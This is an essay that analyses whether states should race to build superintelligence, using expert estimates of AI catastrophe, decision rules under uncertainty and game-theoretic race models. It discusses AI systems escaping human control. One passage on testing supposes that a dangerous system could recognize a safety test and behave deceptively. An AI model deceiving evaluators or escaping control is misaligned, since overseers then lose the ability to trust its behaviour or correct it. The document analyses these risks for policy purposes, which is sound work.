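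The result would be different if China kept the cures to itself. Suppose an American would have 1,400 years to live after an American victory, but only the usual 40 after a Chinese one. On life expectancy alone, the value of rival control would be about 0.03. If China shared the treatments but life under its dominance were half as good, the value would be about 0.5. Assuming an even chance that China would win if the United States held back, and no chance that China would lose control of its AI, the break-even risk is about 49% if China withheld the cures and 25% if it shared them. China would struggle to withhold ordinary drugs, which foreign chemists could copy, but could more easily withhold treatments that only its AI could design.

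If only existing people count, the objection to a long pause is stronger when both countries pause, because the cures would then come later for everyone. But counting only existing people does not justify a race that leaves no time for testing. The 1.3-year pause in Bostrom's example is more than twice as long as a six-month American lead. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

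On the impersonal view, the case for racing depends mainly on how long rival control would last. If rival control made life worthless for 1,000 years but humanity then had a good future of nearly a million years, the value of the whole future would be about 0.999. Under the same assumptions about who would win, the break-even risk would be only 0.05%. If there were a 10% chance that the rival's rule would last forever and reduce the value of the whole future to 0.2, the average value would fall to about 0.92 and the break-even risk would rise to 4%. Someone who counts future generations can therefore support racing only if they think permanent tyranny is fairly likely.

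The case for racing is usually strongest on the national view, which counts the loss of independence as a major harm even if the rival's victory would bring the same cures and leave most of humanity no worse off than an American victory would. A government that took this view could justify exposing its own citizens to more risk than an impartial planner would accept for them.

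## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

A government that has decided what each outcome is worth can calculate its break-even risk, but it still has to judge whether racing is more dangerous than that. Nobody can measure the danger, so governments have to rely on expert opinion, which ranges from almost no risk to near-certain disaster. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choosing without reliable probabilities, but most of them work best when at least one option is safe.

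### What experts estimate

In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited almost 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. It analysed answers from 1,580 of them. The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

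Other studies cover different harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. They gave estimates for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI at least matches the best humans by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about harms over five years, and NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports an estimate from that study for a much less extreme disaster. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects estimates from individual researchers.

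| Source | Harm | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey, in Portfolio | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No deadline | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2100, with slow progress | 2% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2100, with rapid progress | 10% (median) |
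| Survey of 272 experts, in NDTV Profit | Mass casualties or losses over $100 billion from dangerous AI capabilities | By 2030 | 21.5% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Will AI kill us all* | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in *Will AI kill us all* | Extinction | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, in *Will AI kill us all* | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

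A figure of around 10% appears three times in the table, each time for a different event. A government needs to know the chance of catastrophe if it races, and none of these estimates measures that. The survey figures include futures in which governments regulate AI heavily or nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose a researcher thinks that only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and that there is a 50% chance anyone will build it. An overall estimate of 10% then implies a 20% risk if somebody does build it.

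The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come closest to an estimate of extra risk. They put the risk by 2100 8 percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. But progress could be rapid without a race between states, and the question leaves out permanent disempowerment that kills nobody.

The medians also hide wide disagreement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) examined the 1,321 answers to the general question about extinction and disempowerment, and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. For the December 2024 survey, *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) gives a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%, and concludes that the field "can't agree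 on anything".

Discussion does not necessarily resolve disagreement about the probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. After discussion, the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with good records on other subjects, put it at 0.12%.

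### Why nobody can check the estimates

If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, we can check the forecasts by seeing whether it rained on about ten of them. No one can check an estimate of AI catastrophe this way, because there are no past cases. If the catastrophe never happens, a forecast of 10% could still have been reasonable, and if it does happen, there may be no one left to check the forecast. Forecasters with good records earned them on questions that resolved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* acknowledges this about the "superforecasters" in the institute's 2022 tournament.

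Wording can also change the answers. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098, 56 years later, although the two events sound similar. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

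An AI system's answer is not an independent opinion. Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction question. Their median answer was also 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. About 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have published. An official who consulted several models could mistake this repetition for a consensus.

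In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that data do not support such probabilities. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton partly agrees. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) reports him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10% did not seem unreasonable. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, including zero. A government that ignores every estimate will still act as if the risk were either high or low.

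### Expected value with best guesses

To compare the different rules, suppose that a state that races is certain to build superintelligence first. A safe win is again worth 1 and catastrophe 0, and rival control is worth 0.6. The table shows what could happen if the state holds back, with invented best guesses of the probabilities. The last two columns show regret, which is how much worse the state does than it would have done with the other choice.

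| If the state holds back | Value | Best guess | Regret from racing, if racing proves fatal | Regret from holding back, if racing would have been safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It still wins safely | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| The rival builds first and keeps control | 0.6 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The rival builds first and loses control | 0 | 10% | 0 | 1 |

Holding back has an expected value of 0.5 + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.74, so the break-even risk is 26%. A government would race whether it used the survey's median of 10% or its mean of 18.3%. If it gave every researcher's answer equal weight, it should use the mean, because expected value depends on the average of the possible risks. It would hold back if it instead trusted Irving or Williams.

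The rule treats a well-established risk of 20% the same as an even chance that the risk is either 0% or 40%. Many people think that poorly understood dangers deserve more caution than that. *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) also showed that maximizing expected utility can lead people to reject cheap protection against a catastrophe. Under this method, the most that protection can be worth falls as the catastrophe becomes less likely. But protection in the example has a serious downside, because holding back brings a 40% chance of rival control.

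### Maximin and minimax regret

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. Racing and holding back have the same worst outcome, catastrophe, because the state may lose control of superintelligence if it races and the rival may lose control if the state holds back. Maximin therefore does not favor either option.

An official could break the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, but the result depends on how the official lists them. Racing can end only in catastrophe or a safe win, so its second-worst outcome is worth 1. The second-worst outcome of holding back is rival control, worth 0.6, which favours racing. The official could instead list the same possibilities as six situations, by combining each row of the table with racing being either safe or fatal. Racing then scores 0 in three of the six, while holding back scores 0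 in only two, which favours restraint.

Maximin gives a clear answer only if the government rules something out. If the government is sure the rival would keep control of its superintelligence, the worst result of holding back has a value of 0.6, and it should wait even if racing carries only a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe. If it thinks control by the rival is worse than extinction, as the slogan "better dead than Red" implied, it should race even at a 99% risk of catastrophe.

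Under minimax regret, a state chooses the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Racing and holding back tie again in the table, each with a greatest possible regret of 1. A state that races could lose control when it would have won safely by waiting, and if it holds back, a reckless rival could destroy everyone when the state's own project would have been safe.

Here too, the answer depends on which possibilities the government takes seriously. If it rules out a reckless rival, the greatest regret from holding back falls to 0.4, so it should hold back. If it rules out winning safely after a delay, the greatest regret from racing falls to 0.6, so it should race. If it rules out both, it should race only if it values rival control below 0.5. Advocates of each policy can therefore get the answer they want by calling one possibility far-fetched.

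### Precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. The 1992 Rio Declaration said that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. A stronger version forbids an activity that may be dangerous until whoever proposes it shows that it is safe.

Rendall and colleagues' reasoning is close to the weaker version. James Fearon has questioned whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as was true of viruses before modern medicine. With so much at stake, they think even someone who believes the warnings are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them.

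This argument is a persuasive reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not settle whether to race. An advocate of racing can make the same argument about rival control, since a permanent world tyranny is also hard to imagine and would be irreversible. The stronger version of the principle forbids both racing and holding back, because nobody can show that either is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that strong precaution rules out every option when each carries a serious risk.

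In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle, based on John Rawls's conditions for using maximin. The decision-maker must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and must face unacceptable outcomes from the other options but not from the cautious one. The first condition holds for superintelligence, but the third fails when only one state holds back, because its restraint does not guarantee an acceptable outcome. A ban that covered every state might meet the third condition, so the principle fits a worldwide prohibition, such as the one the Future of Life Institute wants, better than restraint by one state.

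Another way to be cautious is to use a range of probabilities. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed calculating each option's expected value at the least favourable probabilities in the range, then choosing the option with the highest value. Suppose a government's advisers put the risk from racing between 1% and 40%, and the chance that the rival builds first if the state holds back between 30% and 70%. They still think a rival that builds first has a one in five chance of losing control. At worst, racing is worth 0.60 and holding back is worth 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6), or about 0.64, so under this rule the government should hold back.

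If the highest estimate for racing were 35% instead of 40%, racing would be worth 0.65 at worst and the government should race. The decision therefore depends on the estimate of the most extreme adviser the government chooses to believe. A government should also be equally cautious about both options. Using the worst case for its own project but its best guess about the rival would favour restraint, and doing the reverse would favour racing.

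### Kavka's rule and Lackey's reply

In *Deterrence, utility, and rational choice*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1980) looked for a rule for choosing between two possible disasters. He considered whether the United States should keep its nuclear weapons, which risked nuclear war, or give them up unilaterally, which risked Soviet domination. Nobody could reliably quantify the probabilities or the harms, but people might still be able to judge which disaster was more likely.

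Kavka's disaster avoidance principle recommends the option less likely to lead to disaster when the possible disasters are comparably bad and the decision-maker knows only which option is more likely to lead to one. Kavka thought Soviet domination of a disarmed West was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence, so the principle favoured keeping the weapons. Maximin would have required him to reject whichever option could lead to the worst outcome, however unlikely that outcome was.

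Douglas Lackey argued for the opposite policy in *Missiles and Morals* (1982). He compared the options by their expected consequences for everyone, including Soviet citizens. Giving up the weapons might make Soviet aggression more likely, but it would rule out a two-sided nuclear war, which he thought would be far worse than anything likely to follow disarmament.

Suppose deterrence carried a 10% chance of nuclear war and disarmament a 30% chance of Soviet domination. The United States should keep its weapons under Kavka's rule, because 10% is less than 30%. Under Lackey's method, it should disarm if nuclear war would be more than three times as bad as Soviet domination. Kavka and Lackey could accept the same probabilities and still reach different conclusions, because Kavka's rule ignores differences in badness once two disasters count as comparable.

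In the AI example, holding back carries a 50% chance of disaster if rival control counts as a disaster comparable to catastrophe. Kavka's rule would then favour racing at any risk below 50%, nearly twice the break-even risk of 26%. If only catastrophe counts, holding back carries a 10% chance of disaster, and the rule favours racing only at risks below 10%. Between 10% and 50%, the decision depends on whether rival control counts as a disaster comparable to catastrophe.

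People who give weight to future generations will mostly say that it does not, because humanity could recover from being ruled by a rival but not from extinction. A government that cares mainly about its nation's independence may say that it does. That government could then use the decision rule if it also knew which option was more likely to end in disaster.

That knowledge is harder to get than it was for Kavka. By 1980 the superpowers had faced each other with nuclear weapons for about 30 years without a nuclear war, which was some evidence that deterrence was unlikely to fail in any given year. Superintelligence has no such record, and when researchers' estimates range from 0% to 70%, few governments can be confident that racing is less likely to end in disaster than holding back. If the two chances were close, say 20% and 21%, it would also be odd to let one percentage point outweigh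 a large difference in harm.

Lackey's argument is also weaker for AI, because a state that gives up superintelligence may still face the worst outcome. In the example, holding back carries about a 10% risk of catastrophe, so even someone who thought rival control almost as good as a safe win should race if racing carried a lower risk.

### When the analysis may be wrong

All these rules need some estimate, or at least a list of what could happen, and engineers may produce an estimate by analysing a system in detail. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out, that analysis could be wrong. The overall risk is then:

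(chance the analysis is sound × the risk it gives) + (chance it is unsound × the risk in that case)

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three kinds of mistake in a risk estimate, which are mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular situation and in the calculation. Checking the arithmetic catches only the last kind. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons. They had assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would contribute little to the explosion. It contributed so much that the bomb released 15 megatons, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

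Such mistakes matter less to a government with a break-even risk of 26% than to one with a very strict limit. Suppose a developer calculates a one in a million chance of losing control, but the analysis has a 5% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about 0.5%, far above a limit like Stuart Russell's but far below 26%.

Allowing for mistakes can also lower a high estimate. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 60% but has a 20% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then 50%. The possibility of error undermines confident claims of safety, but it does not always favour restraint.

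### Convenient estimates

People who want a particular policy can also choose estimates that support it. In the example, an official who raises the rival's chance of building first from 50% to 90% raises the break-even risk from 26% to 47%. If the official also lowers the value of rival control from 0.6 to 0.3, the break-even risk rises to 68%. An opponent of racing can lower it to about 10% by putting the rival's chance at 20% and keeping the other original estimates. All these assumptions are within the range that serious people believe.

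Rendall and colleagues compare the American technology industry's lobbying on China with past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a good example. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet arsenal than the other services did, and some forecasts were for hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25.

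AI companies may also have reasons to understate the danger of their products. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after working at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that executives choose words that "sound sensible" in public but express fear in private, International Business Times reports. Others suspect that talk of extinction helps the companies by making their products seem powerful, which Coxon denied. AI safety researchers can attract more money if people believe the danger is great.

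Governments could reduce the influence of such motives by fixing the values and the decision rule before anyone estimates the probabilities, so that officials cannot adjust the limit to fit the estimates. They could also ask the same independent people to estimate both the risk of losing control and the rival's chance of winning, since a group that studies only one danger tends to know the reasons for taking that one seriously.

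### When waiting to learn is worthwhile

A state with a poor estimate could try to improve it before acting, but this is useful only if a better estimate might change the decision. If the government in the example is sure that the risk from racing is either 10% or 20%, it should race in both cases, so finding out which is true would not help it choose.

Now suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 50%, so that racing and holding back are each worth 0.74 to the government. A study that revealed the true risk would raise this value to 0.86, but if the rival built superintelligence during the study, the value would fall to 0.48. The study is worthwhile if the chance of the rival doing so is below about 32%.

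Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the study gave the right answer only three times out of four, the government could still follow the result, but the government's prospects would be worth about 0.80, and it should accept no more than about a 19% chance that the rival would get there first. A test might be worthless if a dangerous system could recognize it and behave deceptively.

A comfortable lead keeps that chance low, provided the state is right about the size of the lead. A state that does not know how close its rival is cannot tell how long it can safely spend on a study.

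Developers can learn more from a nearly superintelligent system than from a weak one, but by the time they have one, the rival may be close to building its own. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). If he is right, a state that waits for the most informative evidence may lose control of the system while still testing it.

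## What happens when both states reason this way

The rival can make the break-even calculation too, and two limits that each look reasonable can produce an outcome that neither state wants.

Suppose two equally matched states each value a safe win at 1, rival control at 0.6 and catastrophe at 0. Each believes that racing would guarantee it first place at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that holding back would give it an even chance of winning safely or losing to a rival that keeps control. Holding back is then worth 0.8, so the break-even risk is 20%. Both states therefore race, each expecting a value of 0.85. But they cannot both come first. Each has only an even chance of winning, so its expected value is 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, compared with 0.8 if both had held back. A state that stopped alone would do worse still, because its rival would be sure to get there first, and its expected value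 would fall to 0.85 × 0.6, or 0.51.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust game, each state instead prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. States in a trust game will therefore keep a promise to hold back as long as each expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they will break it unless somebody enforces it.

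### How competition wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first formal model of this problem for AI. Each team in the model has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

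A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at v, the value of rival control. Its "enmity" is 1 − v. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and do not know how capable they are. Both start with full precautions. If one team cuts its safety by 1 percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1 point. The added risk of disaster offsets only half of that gain, because the team's own carelessness matters only if it wins, which happens half the time. So it makes the cut, and the other team does the same. They stop when safety has fallen to 50%, because winning is then worth half as much as it was at the start and a further cut would not benefit either team. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have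 with full precautions on both sides, but the winner now has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

That stopping point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The table shows the risk of disaster at equilibrium in several cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
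|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between the states always means less risk. A government that persuades itself that its rival's victory would be as bad as extinction therefore raises both the risk it is willing to accept and the danger of its own project. A higher maximum capability also reduces the risk, because the outcome of the race then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

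Extra teams usually raise the risk, because a team that wins one time in five bears the consequences of its own carelessness less often than one that wins half the time. But they can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

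### What rivals know about each other

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose that one team leads by 0.1, both teams know it, and enmity is 1, so losing is worth nothing to either team. The second team will overtake if it can, by setting its safety just over 0.1 below the leader's. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.1, because the second team's safety can't go below zero. The leader then wins, but with a 90% chance of disaster.

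In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2. If the lead grows to 0.5, the safety level reaches 1, and the leader can take every precaution. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead leaves room for safety, but the more the two sides fear each other, the larger the lead must be to provide the same level of safety.

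In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that information about rivals can either raise or lower the risk. States compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they discover that they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more "decisive", meaning that a small lead in performance does more to raise the chance of victory.

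An early draft of that work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), explains how this changes the earlier result. In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. But real research involves luck, so a team with slightly more computing power may lose to one that finds a better algorithm. When luck matters more, cutting corners on safety does less to improve a state's chance of winning, and most states that know how their capabilities compare with their rivals' respond by spending more on safety. It is then often safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each state to know only its own.

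The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's system can escape control too, the race becomes more dangerous. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take fewer precautions. Each side also has a reason to leave safety to the other, much as countries leave carbon cuts to others, since everyone benefits from the cuts no matter who makes them.

A wide gap between states can also be dangerous, because the state that is behind may gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. According to Emery and colleagues, earlier work by the same group found that a wider gap lowers the risk of disaster when hostility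 is low but raises it when hostility is high. A state that races to build a safe lead over a bitter enemy could therefore increase the danger.

### Whether a worse catastrophe deters anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that when everyone would suffer a catastrophe together, states may still race no matter how bad it would be.

Suppose that a system has an 80% chance of being aligned, that deploying it costs 1 and that a misaligned system would cost each side 20. An aligned system is worth 5 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. A state that deploys first can expect:

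(0.8 × 5) − (0.2 × 20) − 1 = −1

If a state lets its rival deploy an equally risky system, it has no chance of the prize but still faces the catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −4. Deploying gives it −1, so it deploys even though it expects to lose. If a misaligned system would mean a loss of 200 for each side, the expected payoffs become −37 for deploying and −40 for holding back. Deploying is still better by 3 because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way.

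In this example, each state prefers to go first whenever an aligned system is worth more than 1.25. With a catastrophe cost of 20, deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the system is worth more than 6.25. *Strategic Preemption* calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe cost is 200, the upper value rises to 51.25 and the lower one stays at 1.25. A worse catastrophe thus widens the range in which states act against their own interests, without deterring them from going first.

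The paper contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. If neither side fires its missiles, both survive, so all the harm a nuclear war would do counts against starting one. A state that declines to deploy AI has no such protection if its rival goes ahead.

A worse catastrophe can even speed up the race if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20, going first spares the state an expected loss of 2, and if it would mean a loss of 200, going first spares it 20. Even the smaller saving is more than the cost of deploying, so the state would deploy a system that brought it no other benefit in order to preempt a rival it considers more reckless. The rival may well believe the reverse, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

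By the same logic, an AI disaster that people survived would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. *Strategic Preemption* suggests two ways to change them. A developer could have to put up a large deposit and lose it if they deployed a system without independent safety certification, or the winner could be required to share the prize. In the original example, with a catastrophe loss of 20, promising the loser about 44% of the prize would stop either side from deploying until deployment was worthwhile for the two sides combined.

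### When a pause can hold

The calculation in *Strategic Preemption* assumes the race is already under way, so a state that waits can expect its rival to deploy. Other models start earlier, when both states might still hold back, and in those models the size of the catastrophe matters.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), presents one such model. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which represents the added danger. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. At the same pace, each country has a 50% chance of coming first, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected value by 0.3 × 8, or 2.4, before subtracting the shared loss.

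If the shared cost is below 2.4, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2.4, neither gains by accelerating first, so it is stable for both to keep to the normal pace. This is a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a "coordination game". But mutual acceleration is also stable, however high the shared cost is. Once its rival has accelerated, a country bears that cost whatever it does, and accelerating too improves its chance of coming first. The cancellation in *Strategic Preemption* therefore also occurs in the RAND model when the rival is already racing.

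Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that earn something from weaker AI before AGI arrives. In one version, each country commits to a pace until then. Suppose the shared cost is 2, which is slightly too low to sustain a pause in a single round. If there is a 90% chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least 0.04 more per round at the normal pace than by accelerating alone. If that chance is 10%, it has to earn 3.6 more. A country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival accelerates once, but this threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there may be no later rounds in which to carry it out. Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain when AGI seems far away.

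Roussel and colleagues add luck and differences in ability. In their model, C is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. When both states make the same choice, the stronger one usually wins. They find four possible situations, depending on C and the gap between the two states. The table gives the ranges from their equations for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology and a 15% risk of catastrophe from a state that races.

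| Situation | What the states do | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| "Preemption" | Both race | Equal states, C below about 1.6 |
| "Trust" | Each does what it expects the other to do | Equal states, C between about 1.6 and 8.9 |
| "Safe Harmony" | Both pause | Equal states, C above about 8.9 |
| "Subversion" | The leader pauses and the laggard races | A leader with an 88% chance of winning if both pause, C between about 1.4 and 3.6 |

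In the "Subversion" case, racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. That gain tempts the laggard to accept a 15% risk of catastrophe, while the leader would rather risk being overtaken than add to the danger.

More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing attractive at a lower C. If the uncertainty doubles, equal states will both pause once C is above about 2.2 instead of 8.9, because neither can be confident that sprinting would win the race. A smaller prize for the winner also lowers this threshold, which fits Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's finding that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

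Several other works reach similar conclusions under different names. Katzke and Futerman call the contest a "trust dilemma". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls it a "stag hunt", and adds that in its model, fear of losing does not affect whether a mutual pause is stable. Neither state is losing while both pause, so a state that considers breaking the pause weighs the prize of winning against the risk of catastrophe. Fear of losing matters when a state doubts that its rival will keep the pause. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create the conditions for cooperation.

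### Why the models disagree

A simple example shows how a worse catastrophe can deter a state from racing if its rival pauses, but not if its rival races. Two equal states can each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and catastrophe is worth −C. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if one or both race and zero if both pause. A state that races alone is sure to beat its rival.

| What happens | Value to the state | If C is 1 | If C is 5 |
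|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| It pauses and the rival races | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.325 |

If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when 0.5 ≥ 0.85 − 0.15C, or C ≥ 2.33. This is equivalent to valuing rival control at 0.7 or more on a scale where catastrophe is worth 0. Below 0.7 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it they are in a trust game.

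If the rival races, the state faces an expected loss of 0.15C whatever it does. Joining the race gives it an even chance of winning, worth 0.425, so racing is better even if C is a million. *Strategic Preemption* and the more hopeful papers therefore describe different cases of the same model, which differ in whether the rival races.

No state can be sure what its rival will do. If C, the size of the catastrophe, is 3, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 81% likely to pause. This threshold falls to 52% if C is 5 and to 27% if C is 10. But even a greater catastrophe cannot make a state pause if its rival is certain to race.

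The example also assumes that two racing states are no more dangerous than one. Suppose joining the race raises the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 25%, because the rival hurries in response or because there are now two systems that could escape. Joining is then worth 0.375 − 0.25C, compared with −0.15C for pausing. Pausing is better once C exceeds 3.75, even though the rival keeps racing and is then certain to win. The next table shows how this limit changes with the risk that joining adds.

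| Risk of catastrophe if both race | Pausing against a racing rival is better if C is above | Equivalent value of rival control (v) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (joining adds nothing) | No value of C is high enough | None |
| 16% | 42 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 8 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 0.79 |

The models therefore differ mainly in whether a state's own restraint changes the total risk. If it doesn't, the state gains no safety by holding back alone, so the severity of the catastrophe is irrelevant to its choice. If restraint reduces the risk, even by a few percentage points, a state that considers extinction much worse than defeat may have good reason to stop while its rival continues.

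A state that pauses may lower the risk of catastrophe even if its rival keeps racing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader takes more precautions when its nearest rival is further behind, so a laggard that drops back makes the leader's project safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a paused state sometimes wins anyway, and its system is safe when it does. With equal states and little uncertainty, a state that pauses against a racing rival still has an 18% chance of winning, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. A high enough C therefore favours pausing in their model even against a racer. An author's comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that if a loser's system could also cause a catastrophe, then within a range of high risks each side should pause whatever the other does.

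That last possibility seems to conflict with the 2022 draft by Emery, Park and Trager, in which the race is worse if the loser's system is also dangerous, because the two models concern different decisions. A state deciding whether to build a system has more reason to refuse if that system could do harm even after losing the race. Once both states are building, each has less reason to invest in safety, because it can't remove the danger from the other's system.

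Restraint could also increase the total risk. If the state with the safer project withdraws, only the more dangerous project remains. To establish that its project is safer, a government would need evidence from more than its own developers, since almost every developer believes it is more careful than its competitors.

### How far to trust the models

These models show what follows from their assumptions, some of which are doubtful, and none of them estimates how likely a catastrophe is. Roussel and colleagues' paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Anyone can check the paper's equations, but they do not show that real governments value C highly enough to pause.

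Most of the models treat each state as a single decision-maker, but several American companies are competing with each other as well as with China, and a president who wants a pause may face an election before the pause brings any benefit. A company may also value being first more than its government does. Each extra competitor could defect, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make pausing rational in fewer cases. They also expect that a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, would be rational only in very specific circumstances.

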